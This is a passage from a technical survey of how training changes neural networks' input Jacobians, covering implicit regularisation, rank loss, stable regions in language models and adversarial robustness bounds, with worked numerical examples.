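Gradient flow on $\tilde L$ has an extra term, $-\tfrac{h^2}{2}H\nabla L$, which cancels the unwanted one, so it agrees with gradient descent up to an error of order $h^3$. For the loss $w^2/2$, starting at $w=1$ with $h=0.1$, gradient descent reaches 0.9. Gradient flow reaches 0.9048 on the original loss and 0.9003 on the modified one.

For a network with one output, Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021), in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, write the loss gradient for one example as $\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta f$, where $\epsilon$ is the prediction minus the target. The penalty for that example is proportional to $h\,\epsilon^2\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2$. Dherin and colleagues (2022) extend this to several outputs and to batches of $B$ examples, for which the penalty's strength is proportional to $h/B$. The batch version also contains products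 of different examples' gradients, which are negative and offset some of the penalty if the gradients point in opposing directions.

Finally, a small weight gradient limits the input gradient. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, derive this from the first layer, which multiplies the input $x$ by $W_1$. Let $g$ contain the derivatives of one output with respect to the first layer's pre-activations. The gradient with respect to $W_1$ is $g\,x^\top$, with norm $\|g\|\,\|x\|$, and the gradient with respect to the input is $W_1^\top g$. Therefore

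$$\|\nabla_xf\|\;\le\;\frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1}f\| .$$

For logit 1 of the small network at $(1,2)$, the weight gradient has norm 3.16, so the input gradient's norm can be at most 3.26. Its actual value is 2.24.

Multiplying $W_1$ by 10 and dividing $W_2$ by 10 reduces the first layer's weight gradient tenfold but leaves the network's function and input Jacobian unchanged, so a small first-layer gradient doesn't guarantee a small input Jacobian. The 2022 paper by Dherin and colleagues avoids this problem with a bound that includes the weight gradients of all layers, since the same rescaling makes the second layer's gradient ten times larger. But the bound can be loose. For the small network, it limits the squared norm of the logit Jacobian to 38, while the true value is 6. The connection between weight gradients and the input Jacobian also weakens as the layers' spectral norms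 grow, which Dherin and colleagues note usually happens during training.

### Why the penalty fades

The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, so it is zero when the network fits the data exactly, however steep the function is. With cross-entropy, it can be smaller for a steeper function. In the small network, $\epsilon^2$ times the squared weight gradient of the margin is 0.298 at $(1,2)$. Multiplying both weight matrices by 1.1 raises the norm of the logit Jacobian by 21% but reduces this product to 0.169, because the error shrinks faster than the gradient grows.

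In a bias-free ReLU network of any depth with two classes, scaling up all the weights lowers the penalty on any example whose margin exceeds about 1.3. The penalty can restrain sensitivity early in training, when errors are large, but later it can add to the growth of the weights.

The derivation also requires small steps. At the edge of stability, each step of gradient descent on a quadratic loss moves $w$ to $-w$, while gradient flow on the modified loss would shrink $w$ to 2% of its size over the same time. The penalty therefore doesn't describe motion along the sharpest directions in much of ordinary training.

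### A limit that remains at zero loss

Ma and Ying analyse a second effect of step size, which doesn't depend on the remaining error. Suppose a network trained with squared error fits every example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch, can stay near this solution only if small deviations in the weights die out.

To see where the limit comes from, let $a$ be the weight gradient of the output at one example, perpendicular to the gradients at all other examples. A step of size $h$ on this example alone multiplies a deviation along $a$ by $1-h\|a\|^2$, so the deviation grows if $\|a\|^2$ exceeds $2/h$. With random batches of $B$ examples from a much larger training set, the mean squared deviation grows if $\|a\|^2$ exceeds about $2B/h$. For $h=0.1$ and $B=20$, this limits the norm of the weight gradient to about 20. If the first layer's spectral norm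 is 2 and the input has length 10, the norm of the input gradient can then be at most about 4.

Ma and Ying treat the general case and bound higher moments of the gradients. They tested the connection on a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Networks with small weight gradients also had small input gradients. Larger steps and smaller batches tended to make both gradients smaller.

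Cross-entropy weakens this limit. With two classes, the curvature of the loss contains a factor of $p(1-p)$, so the limit applies to $p(1-p)\|a\|^2$, where $a$ is now the weight gradient of the margin. At 99.9% confidence, that factor is about 0.001, so $\|a\|$ can be about 32 times as large as it could be without the factor. A large step size therefore limits the weight gradient much less in a confident classifier than in a network trained with squared error.

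### What the geometric complexity experiments add

In 2022, Dherin and colleagues tested the effect of learning rate and batch size on ResNet18 with CIFAR-10. They used SGD without momentum, data augmentation or a learning rate schedule, and varied one setting at a time. All the networks reached zero training loss. Higher learning rates and smaller batches each consistently gave lower geometric complexity and higher test accuracy. Experiments with momentum and with Adam gave very similar results.

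These results support the view that large steps and small batches lower the norm, but they don't show why. The implicit penalty and the stability limit both predict this effect. When the networks were measured may also contribute. In the 2021 experiment, Dherin and colleagues measured each network when its test accuracy was highest, which could be at a different training loss for each step size. Measuring all networks at the same training loss would remove this difference.

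These experiments also compare trained networks only with each other, so they don't show that training reduced complexity. The 2022 paper found that ReLU networks, especially deep ones, have close to zero complexity before training. Such a network must become more sensitive to its input as it learns to separate the classes, even if a large step size makes the increase smaller.

### An equation for the upper bound

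Luo, McDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Induced Dynamics of Lipschitz Continuity in Neural Networks*, describe the effect of training with a stochastic differential equation, which combines steady change with random fluctuations. Their quantity $K$ is the product of the layers' spectral norms, the loose upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. It changes according to

$$\frac{dK}{K}=(\mu+\kappa)\,dt+\lambda_K\,d\omega ,$$

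where $\omega$ is a random walk.

The term $\mu$ measures how much the average gradient stretches each layer along the direction that the layer already amplifies most. The term $\lambda_K$ describes the fluctuations that arise because the gradient varies slightly from batch to batch. The same noise also produces $\kappa$, which is never negative. Noise that averages to zero can still raise the norm on average. For example, if a two-by-two matrix has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, changing the top right entry to either $0.1$ or $-0.1$ raises the spectral norm from 1 to 1.005.

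Luo and colleagues tested the equation on a network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Over 30,000 steps, the calculated $K$ closely followed the observed $K$, including in runs with batch normalisation or label smoothing. However, they calculated $K$ from gradients recorded during the same runs, so the test shows that the equation correctly converts gradients into changes in $K$, but not that it can forecast $K$ before training.

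In a longer run of 153,270 steps on CIFAR-10, $\mu$ contributed most of the growth and $\kappa$ was typically about a tenth as large. $K$ was still rising at the end, and Luo and colleagues conclude that it grows without limit. A positive $\kappa$ doesn't imply this, because a positive rate can shrink fast enough for the total growth to stay finite. With cross-entropy, the noise variance falls roughly with the square of the errors, so $\kappa$ should shrink as the network fits the data.

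The equation also shows why $K$ is a poor substitute for the measured Jacobian. Smaller batches have noisier gradients, which increases $\kappa$ and so raises the layers' spectral norms. But smaller batches lowered the measured sensitivity in experiments by Ma and Ying and by Dherin and colleagues. $K$ can rise while the measured sensitivity falls because $K$ does not account for changes in alignment, which contributed most to the growth in Lowell and Kastner's networks.

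### Which force wins

The starting norm matters most in early training. A network that starts almost flat has to become steeper to separate the classes, whatever its step size or weight decay. Training lowers the norm overall only if the network starts steeper than the labels require and something then removes the excess slope. Input noise and weight decay can do this, but the implicit penalty is less reliable because it fades as the errors shrink.

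After the network fits its training data, the loss function matters more. With cross-entropy and no weight decay or label smoothing, the margins keep growing, and the logit norm usually grows with them. This is consistent with the long, slowing rise in Khromov and Singh's runs. Weight decay and label smoothing can stop the logits from growing, although the layers may continue to align. With squared error, large steps and small batches limit the norm, but a network that starts well below the limit can still become many times more sensitive before reaching it.

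## How training changes the directions a network responds to

A network can lose most of its responsive directions while its Jacobian norm stays level or rises. The four-by-four identity matrix has a Frobenius norm of 2 and responds equally to all four input directions. The diagonal matrix with entries $(2,0,0,0)$ has the same norm but responds to only one. If training turned the identity into a diagonal matrix with entries $(3,0,0,0)$, the norm would rise by half even though the matrix would no longer respond to three of the four directions. The rising norms in Khromov and Singh's runs are therefore compatible with a loss of rank.

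### Counting directions

The participation ratio, $(\sum_i\sigma_i^2)^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^4$, is $4^2/16=1$ for the first matrix and $4^2/4=4$ for the identity. The entropy version with unsquared singular values and the stable rank, $\sum_i\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, give the same two values. So does the numerical rank, which *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) defines as the number of singular values at least $\epsilon$ times the largest. The measures differ for matrices between these two.

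| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Entropy version | Numerical rank, $\epsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.9, 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 2.87 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Raising the threshold $\epsilon$ to 0.2 lowers the numerical rank of the middle matrix from 4 to 1, so a numerical rank is hard to interpret without its threshold.

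A ten-class classifier's logit Jacobian has ten rows, so its rank is at most ten. For a 784-pixel image, this means at least 774 independent directions have no first-order effect on the logits, both before and after training. Training can change which directions these are and how evenly the logits respond to the others.

### Averaging over the data

To find the directions that a network uses across a whole data set, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, use the average gradient outer product. For a network with several outputs it is

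$$G=\frac1n\sum_{p=1}^{n}J(x_p)^\top J(x_p),$$

a matrix with one row and one column per input coordinate. For any direction $v$ of length one, $v^\top Gv$ is the mean of $\|J(x_p)\,v\|^2$, the squared response to a small step along $v$. The eigenvectors of $G$ are therefore perpendicular input directions ranked by how strongly the network responds to them on average. The trace of $J^\top J$ is the squared Frobenius norm of $J$, so the trace of $G$ is the mean squared norm. For logits and training inputs, that is the geometric complexity.

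In the small network, averaging over the inputs $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ gives

$$G=\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}4.5&2\\2&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace is 6, which is the squared norm at each input. The eigenvalues are 5.5 along $(2,1)$ and 0.5 along $(-1,2)$, so the $(2,1)$ direction accounts for 92% of the mean squared response.

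A direction missing from $G$ is missing at every input in the average, because a mean of squares is zero only if every term is. But a direction can be present in $G$ and still be missing at some inputs. If a network responds only to $x_1$ at one input and only to $x_2$ at another, both Jacobians have rank one but $G$ has rank two. $G$ can therefore have full rank even when the Jacobian at each input has lost most of its rank.

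### What the average shows in trained networks

Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that training makes $W_1^\top W_1$ proportional to $G$, where $W_1$ is the first layer's weight matrix. They propose that the same relation holds at each later layer, with derivatives taken with respect to that layer's input. In networks trained on four tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation between these two matrices at the first layer was at least 0.97. On 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation at each layer was above 0.85.

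Some of this agreement comes from the chain rule. If $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the first layer's pre-activations, then $G$ equals $W_1^\top AW_1$, where $A$ is the average of $gg^\top$. If $A$ were a multiple of the identity, the match would be perfect for any weights, trained or not. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence for a learning mechanism than they look, but they still mean the first layer's weights are a good guide to the directions these networks use.

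The directions a network responds to can keep changing after it fits the training data almost perfectly. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on 500 images of planes and 53 of trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. The network reached nearly 100% training accuracy while its test accuracy stayed at about 80%. With further training, the average $G$ placed more weight on the star's pixels, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%.

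The diagonal of $G$ contains the mean squared response to each pixel, and it can show when a network relies on the wrong part of an image. For a network trained to detect lipstick, the diagonal highlighted the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with one person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.66%, whereas replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance.

### From random directions to learned ones

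In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) analyse the same matrix before training and how it first changes during training, averaging it over random starting weights as well as inputs. For fully connected ReLU networks, the average before training is a multiple of the identity, so these networks have no preferred direction on average.

Their simplest case is a linear model, $f(x)=\theta^\top x$, whose input gradient is $\theta$ everywhere. Under gradient flow on half the summed squared error, the weights change at the rate $\dot\theta=-\sum_\mu(\theta^\top x_\mu-y_\mu)\,x_\mu$. Suppose the starting weights have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Multiplying by $\theta^\top$ and averaging removes the labels $y_\mu$, because $\theta$ averages to zero, and leaves

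$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\theta\theta^\top\big]=-2\sigma^2\sum_\mu x_\mu x_\mu^\top .$$

The minus sign means that training at first reduces sensitivity, most strongly along the directions in which the inputs are largest. At this stage, training is mostly undoing the network's initial random function. Sensitivity along directions that predict the labels then has to grow.

For example, suppose the weights start at $(1,1)$ and the labels are $y=3x_1$. If both coordinates vary independently in the data, training ends at $(3,0)$, so the norm rises from 1.41 to 3 and the response to $x_2$ disappears. If $x_2$ is zero in every training example, training ends at $(3,1)$, and the model keeps its initial response to $x_2$, which the data neither support nor correct.

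For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Movahedi and colleagues prove that the first change is again proportional to the data's covariance, in the limit of many inputs and neurons. In a simple convolutional network, the first change is the covariance projected onto the directions the untrained network already responds to. Some architectures respond to few directions before training. For instance, a layer that averages neighbouring pixels cancels any pattern that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$.

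Movahedi and colleagues hypothesise that a network that is unresponsive to some input directions at the start of training stays unresponsive to them throughout. In their test, two classes formed concentric circles in a plane, and all other input dimensions contained noise. Fully connected networks learned the task for any orientation of the plane. ResNet18 learned it when the untrained architecture responded to both axes of the plane, but not when it responded to only one. In the second case, it still lowered its training loss by using the noise. The proofs cover only the very start of training in simple networks, but the experiment is good evidence that a direction missing at the start can stay missing even when the task needs it.

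### One direction per training example

According to a theorem by Walker and colleagues, a classifier minimises its training loss under a limit on $\|J\|_F^2+\|b\|^2$ when its Jacobian $J$ at each training input $x$ is a rank-one matrix $c\,x^\top$ for some vector $c$. Here $b$ is the constant in the local affine map. The logits of such a classifier, which they call normal-aligned, respond only to changes along $x$. The theorem assumes that the network can change its loss on each example independently of the others, a condition they call sparse data.

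The small network shows why. Without biases, the logits of a ReLU network are $f(x)=J\,x$, so at $(1,2)$ the Jacobian splits into

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&1.6\\0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1.2&-0.6\\-0.4&0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first part has rows parallel to $(1,2)$ and produces the logits $(4,2)$. The second part has rows perpendicular to $(1,2)$ and contributes nothing to the logits at this input, although it makes up 2 of the 6 units of squared norm. If the norm is limited, moving those 2 units to the first part would produce larger logits.

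Standard training sets no such limit on the Jacobian, and the loss at $x$ doesn't depend on the perpendicular part. Walker and colleagues conclude that training leaves this part in place. That holds for a single example, but the layers share their weights across examples, so fitting another input can still change the perpendicular part. Noise on the input or a penalty on the Jacobian norm acts on it directly, because a perturbed input is no longer parallel to $x$.

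In a fully connected network trained on part of MNIST, stronger data augmentation reduced alignment, as expected if denser data makes each example less independent. On MNIST with cross-entropy loss, test accuracy began to rise after 329 epochs with the Jacobian penalty, compared with 2,070 without it. The penalty both aligns the Jacobian and lowers its norm, so either effect could explain the speed-up.

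### Depth lowers rank without any training

Adding a layer to a chain can lower the exact rank of the input-to-hidden Jacobian but cannot raise it, because a matrix product $AB$ never has a higher rank than $A$ or $B$. Feng and colleagues measured numerical rank in six trained ImageNet classifiers, including ResNets and vision transformers. They computed only the Jacobian columns for a small patch of input pixels, because the full Jacobian of part of ResNet50 would have taken more than 150 gigabytes of memory and several days for a single image. The numerical rank of these partial Jacobians fell with depth in all six networks.

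The theorem doesn't quite cover numerical rank, which can rise from one layer to the next. If one layer's Jacobian has singular values 1 and 0.001, its numerical rank at $\epsilon=0.01$ is 1. A second layer that amplifies only the weaker direction, by a factor of 1000, raises the numerical rank of the product to 2. For products of square Gaussian matrices, Feng and colleagues prove that all singular values except the largest become negligible relative to it as depth increases.

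Comparing early and late layers of a trained network can't show whether training lowered the Jacobian's rank at any given layer. Deep ReLU networks can have a low effective rank before training, so testing for a loss of rank requires measuring the same layer's Jacobian at the initial weights, with the same threshold.

### Does neural collapse flatten the network?

When classifiers are trained well past the point where they make no errors on the training set, their last-hidden-layer activations for training images of the same class move toward a common average, until the variation within the class is negligible. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this pattern neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. Neural collapse does not by itself show that the network has stopped responding to differences within a class, or that its input-to-hidden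 Jacobian is small at those images.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The function $h(x)=\sin(2\pi x)$ is zero at $x=0$, 1 and 2, so three training examples at those points would have identical activations, yet its slope at each of them is $2\pi$. More generally, suppose two images $x$ and $x+\delta$ have the same activations. Adding up the changes along the line between them gives

$$\int_0^1J(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt=0 .$$

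This equation constrains only the average response in the direction $\delta$ along the line. The Jacobian can be large at both ends if the changes cancel in between, and the equation doesn't restrict directions perpendicular to $\delta$.

If every training image sat in a flat area wide enough to include the test images of its class, the activations of those test images would coincide too. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that they don't for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. It also describes several settings in which stronger collapse on the training set went with worse test performance. Narrow flat areas may still exist around training images, but only measuring the Jacobian could reveal them.

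### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a hidden state, the vector of activations it carries from step to step. Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, trained 500 such networks to remember a position on a circle and reproduce it after a delay. They counted how many principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, captured 95% of the variance in the hidden state. In a network with large starting weights, the count was about 40 before training and much lower afterwards. In networks with small starting weights, it was already low before training.

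This collapse, like the one Li and colleagues reported in language models, is in the spread of activations, not in the derivative. Hazelden and colleagues also studied an operator, $\mathcal P$, that maps a small change in the hidden state at any time to the resulting changes at all later times. An input change affects the hidden state through the input weights, so the input Jacobian is $\mathcal P$ applied to those weights. The effective rank of $\mathcal P$ was high both before and after training. The input Jacobian can still have a low rank if there are few input weights, but these networks kept their general capacity to pass on small disturbances.

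They attribute the low-dimensional activity to a second operator, $\mathcal K$, which describes how errors become changes to the weights and then to the dynamics. Its effective rank was only about 7, even in networks with the largest starting weights. This low rank explains why each update adds changes along few directions, but it does not fully explain why the original 40 components disappear, since something must also damp them.

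In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dobson and Ragni (2026) track the stable rank of the input Jacobian, which places the derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to every earlier input side by side in one matrix. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers and the sequence has two scalar inputs. If the columns are $(1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, both inputs affect the state in the same way, so a change in one can't be distinguished from a change in the other. If the columns are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, each input affects a different number in the state, so the changes can be distinguished. The Frobenius norm is $\sqrt2$ in both cases, but the stable rank is 1 in the first and 2 in the second.

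In untrained networks with 200 hidden neurons, the stable rank levelled off far below 200 over 100 steps. This happened even with orthogonal recurrent weights, which kept the responses to early and late inputs about equally large. A network can therefore respond about equally strongly to all past inputs and still fail to distinguish between them, even before training.

Dobson and Ragni then built a network that stores each input in its own block of the hidden state, so that the stable rank grows steadily. It solved two standard memory tasks, repeating ten symbols after a delay and adding two marked numbers in a long sequence. The orthogonal network failed at both when the sequences were long. The comparison doesn't isolate stable rank, because storing every input separately also makes the tasks easier. A running sum, which needs few directions, could also solve the adding task, and training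 reorganised the block network's stable rank to fit that task.

### Stable regions in language models

A transformer carries a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) predicted flat areas around the vectors a model normally produces. They start from the idea that models store more features than the vector has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. A model that computes with such features has to suppress the small errors the overlap causes, and one way to do that is to ignore small changes in the vector.

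Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, mapped these regions in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the first layer's output at the last token for each of two prompts, giving vectors $A$ and $B$. Then they ran the rest of the model from $A+\alpha(B-A)$ for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and measured how far the last layer's activations moved from their values at $\alpha=0$.

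For unrelated prompts, the distance barely changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off. In models with random weights, it grew almost linearly. The jump was steeper in larger models and after more training. The path from one prompt to another usually crossed a single steep border, but hundreds or thousands of the model's gates (internal units that act roughly like on/off switches) changed sign along the way, so the flat areas are much larger than the linear regions of a ReLU network. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

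The measured activations come before the softmax, so high confidence can't explain the flatness, though it might explain the dips that Novak and colleagues found on MNIST. But the curves show distance as a fraction of the total change, so they don't show its absolute size. If 90% of the change happens within a tenth of the path, the relative slope is 9 at the border and 0.11 elsewhere, compared with 1 for a straight line. If the curve was straight before training and training made the total change ten times as large, the slope in the flat parts would be 1.1 times its original value. Sharper curves therefore show that sensitivity became more uneven, but it may not have fallen anywhere.

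The derivative is also taken with respect to an internal activation. Getting the input Jacobian requires multiplying it by the first layer's Jacobian, which could amplify or shrink a small change to the token embedding. The experiment changes only the last token's vector, in the direction of another prompt's vector.

Related tests on GPT-2 suggest that the flat areas are specific to real activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into a few learned directions. The artificial activations had no flat areas around them, even when their statistics resembled those of real ones. Averaging the Jacobian norm over artificial activations could therefore miss the flat areas.

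### When a lost direction matters

It is useful for a network to be insensitive to an input direction if moving along it doesn't change the correct answer. A digit classifier should be insensitive to faint background noise, but not to the stroke that turns a 3 into an 8. We can't distinguish these cases from the Jacobian alone, because it doesn't include the labels.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed that trained networks are insensitive to many changes that matter for the task. On MNIST and ImageNet, one can change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the hidden activations. These are large changes to the image, whereas a zero singular value of the Jacobian guarantees only that very small steps have no effect.

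Jacobsen and colleagues partly blame the cross-entropy loss. If two features each identify the class in the training data, a network can reach a low loss by using one and ignoring the other. In another experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, every truck image had a gold star in the corner and every plane image had a black one, and the network relied only on the star. If the truck were replaced with a plane and the gold star kept, the network would probably still classify the image as a truck.

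Training a classifier to withstand small perturbations can make it even less sensitive to meaningful changes. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to keep the same prediction within a fixed distance of each image were more vulnerable to meaningful changes that left their prediction the same. The fixed distance is likely the reason, because if some images within it belong to a different class, training rewards the network for ignoring the difference it should detect.

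## The link to robustness

A classifier is robust at an input if no small change to that input alters the predicted class. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The size of the change an attacker needs depends on both the Jacobian norm and how far the correct class's score is above the others. The norm can therefore rise many times over during training, as it did in Khromov and Singh's runs, without making the network easier to fool.

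### The distance to the decision boundary

At the decision boundary, two classes tie for the highest logit, so the margin $m$ is zero. For a small change $\delta$, the margin becomes approximately

$$m(x+\delta)\approx m(x)+\nabla m\cdot\delta .$$

Among all changes of length $r$, the one that points straight against $\nabla m$ lowers the margin most, by $r\,\|\nabla m\|$. The margin therefore reaches zero at a distance of about

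$$r=\frac{m}{\|\nabla m\|}.$$

In the small network at $(1,2)$, the margin is 2 and its gradient is $(2,0)$, so the estimated distance to a tie is $2/2=1$. The estimate is exact here because moving one unit to the left leads to $(0,2)$, where both logits are 2, and no tie is closer. Doubling the output weights doubles the margin to 4 and its gradient to $(4,0)$, so the distance is still $4/4=1$. The norm of the logit Jacobian doubles from 2.45 to 4.90, but robustness does not change.

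The norm can also fall without any gain in robustness. Subtracting the average of the two logits from each of them leaves the margin unchanged but changes the rows of the Jacobian to $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, which lowers the norm from 2.45 to 1.41. This removes only the part of the Jacobian that shifts both logits equally, and such shifts cannot change the predicted class.

With more than two classes, the nearest decision boundary may belong to a class other than the runner-up. If the runner-up's score is 2 below the top score and the gradient of that gap has norm 2, its boundary is 1 away. Another class with a gap of 3 and a gradient of norm 6 has a boundary only 0.5 away. The distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest value, over all the other classes, of the gap divided by the norm of its gradient.

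Attacks on images usually limit the change to each pixel, not the total length of the perturbation. If each input coordinate may change by at most $\epsilon$, the best attack moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the margin. The margin then falls by $\epsilon$ times the gradient's L1 norm, the sum of its absolute entries, so this norm replaces the Euclidean norm in the formula.

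Longer training can still harm robustness if the gradients grow faster than the margins. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could improve test accuracy but severely damaged robustness.

### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

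The first-order distance is only an estimate, because the gradient can change on the way to the boundary. A Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee. If the logits have a Lipschitz constant of $K$, an input change of length $r$ changes the gap between any two of them by at most $\sqrt2\,Kr$. The predicted class therefore can't change within a distance of

$$r=\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,K}.$$

For the small network, the true distance at $(1,2)$ is 1. The exact Lipschitz constant, 2.41, certifies a distance of 0.59, and the product of the layers' spectral norms, 3.99, certifies only 0.35. Even the exact constant underestimates the distance because it allows for the largest possible change in the logits, and here part of that change shifts both logits equally, which doesn't affect the margin. The margin itself has a Lipschitz constant of 2, which certifies the full distance of 1.

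The product bound is much more pessimistic for large networks. Scaman and Virmaux computed a bound of 36 million for AlexNet, so a margin of 10 certifies robustness only within a distance of about 0.0000002.

A local Lipschitz constant gives a better guarantee than a global one because it ignores steep regions far from the input. If the margin is $m$ at the input and its gradient has norm at most $G$ everywhere within a distance $R$, the class can't change within $R$ or $m/G$, whichever is smaller. But $G$ has to be an upper bound over the whole ball, so the largest gradient norm found at sampled points isn't enough.

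Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, directly compute lower and upper bounds on every output over all inputs within $\epsilon$ of an image in each coordinate. An exact solver can take hours on a network with a few thousand neurons. A faster method replaces each ReLU with linear constraints but overestimates the output ranges. In a comparison on nearly 200 networks, the overestimate was usually small but occasionally very large.

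Even exact ranges can be pessimistic because they treat the outputs as independent. If both coordinates of $(1,2)$ may change by up to 0.6, logit 1 lies between 2.2 and 5.8 and logit 2 between 1.4 and 2.6. The ranges overlap, so they don't rule out a change of class, even though reaching the boundary takes a change of 1. They overlap because logit 1 reaches its minimum when $x_2$ is lowered and logit 2 reaches its maximum when $x_2$ is raised, which can't happen at the same time.

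### Random noise and chosen changes

An attacker picks the direction in which the network is most sensitive, whereas random noise mostly misses it. With $d$ input coordinates, the worst-case stretch is $\sigma_1$ and the typical stretch in a random direction is $\|J\|_F/\sqrt d$, so their ratio is

$$\frac{\sigma_1\sqrt d}{\|J\|_F}=\sqrt{\frac{d}{\text{stable rank}}} .$$

The ratio of the worst change to a typical one therefore grows with the number of input coordinates and with how unequal the singular values are. It is only 1.3 in the small network. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, and a ten-logit Jacobian has a stable rank between 1 and 10, so the ratio is between 18 and 55.

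Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier's margin is linear in the input and the decision boundary is a distance of 1 from a given image. Gaussian noise with a typical length of 10 would cross the boundary only if its component toward the boundary were at least 5.5 standard deviations above the mean, but an attacker could cross it with a change a tenth as long. Surviving random noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to attack.

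*A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (Katende, 2026) proposes measuring the gap between the worst and typical output change by dividing the largest singular value by the median one. This ratio leaves out the many input directions that have no first-order effect on the outputs. If all ten singular values of a CIFAR-10 classifier are equal, the ratio is 1, but the worst change is still 18 times the typical one.

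Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain how the per-pixel version of the gap grows with image size. An output neuron with $d$ inputs and random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt d$ illustrates this. If every input changes by $\epsilon$ with a random sign, most of the effects cancel and the output changes by about $\epsilon$. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up to about $\epsilon\sqrt d$. The paper proves the same growth for deep ReLU networks with starting weights at $s=2$. The L2 norm of each logit's gradient doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but its L1 norm grows like $\sqrt d$.

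To test whether this still holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks on each size. The L1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$, and so did vulnerability, although test accuracy stayed the same. Copied pixels add no information, so the growth came from the networks rather than the images. Training on adversarial examples weakened the dependence on size and eventually removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about the same point.

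### Training with a Jacobian penalty

Penalties on input derivatives predate the interest in adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun's double backpropagation (1991) penalises the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the input. The name comes from the extra backward pass, which differentiates this gradient with respect to the weights. Drucker and LeCun wanted to improve generalisation.

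Rifai and colleagues' contractive autoencoder penalises the input-to-hidden Jacobian instead. An autoencoder computes a hidden representation $h(x)$ and then reconstructs the input from it with a second function $g$. The contractive version minimises

$$\|x-g(h(x))\|^2+\lambda\,\|J_h(x)\|_F^2 ,$$

averaged over the training inputs. If the data lie along a line, reconstruction requires the hidden layer to respond to movement along it, and the penalty removes the response to movement across it. No labels are involved, so the penalty can't favour the directions that matter for classification. With S-shaped hidden neurons, training can also lower the penalty by pushing them onto the flat parts of their curves, without making the weights smaller.

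Hoffman and colleagues penalise the Jacobian of the logits:

$$\text{classification loss}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\overline{\|J\|_F^2},$$

where the bar is an average over the batch. Gu and Rigazio had proposed such a penalty against adversarial attacks in 2014, but they penalised each layer separately to save computation. Estimating the norm by random projection made the full penalty affordable. On MNIST, training took about 1.3 times as long as without it.

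| Data and network | Penalty | Clean accuracy | Logit norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | None | 98.9% | 32.9 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | $\lambda=0.01$ | 99.0% | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | None | 76.8% | 115.1 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | $\lambda=0.01$ | 75.4% | 4.0 |

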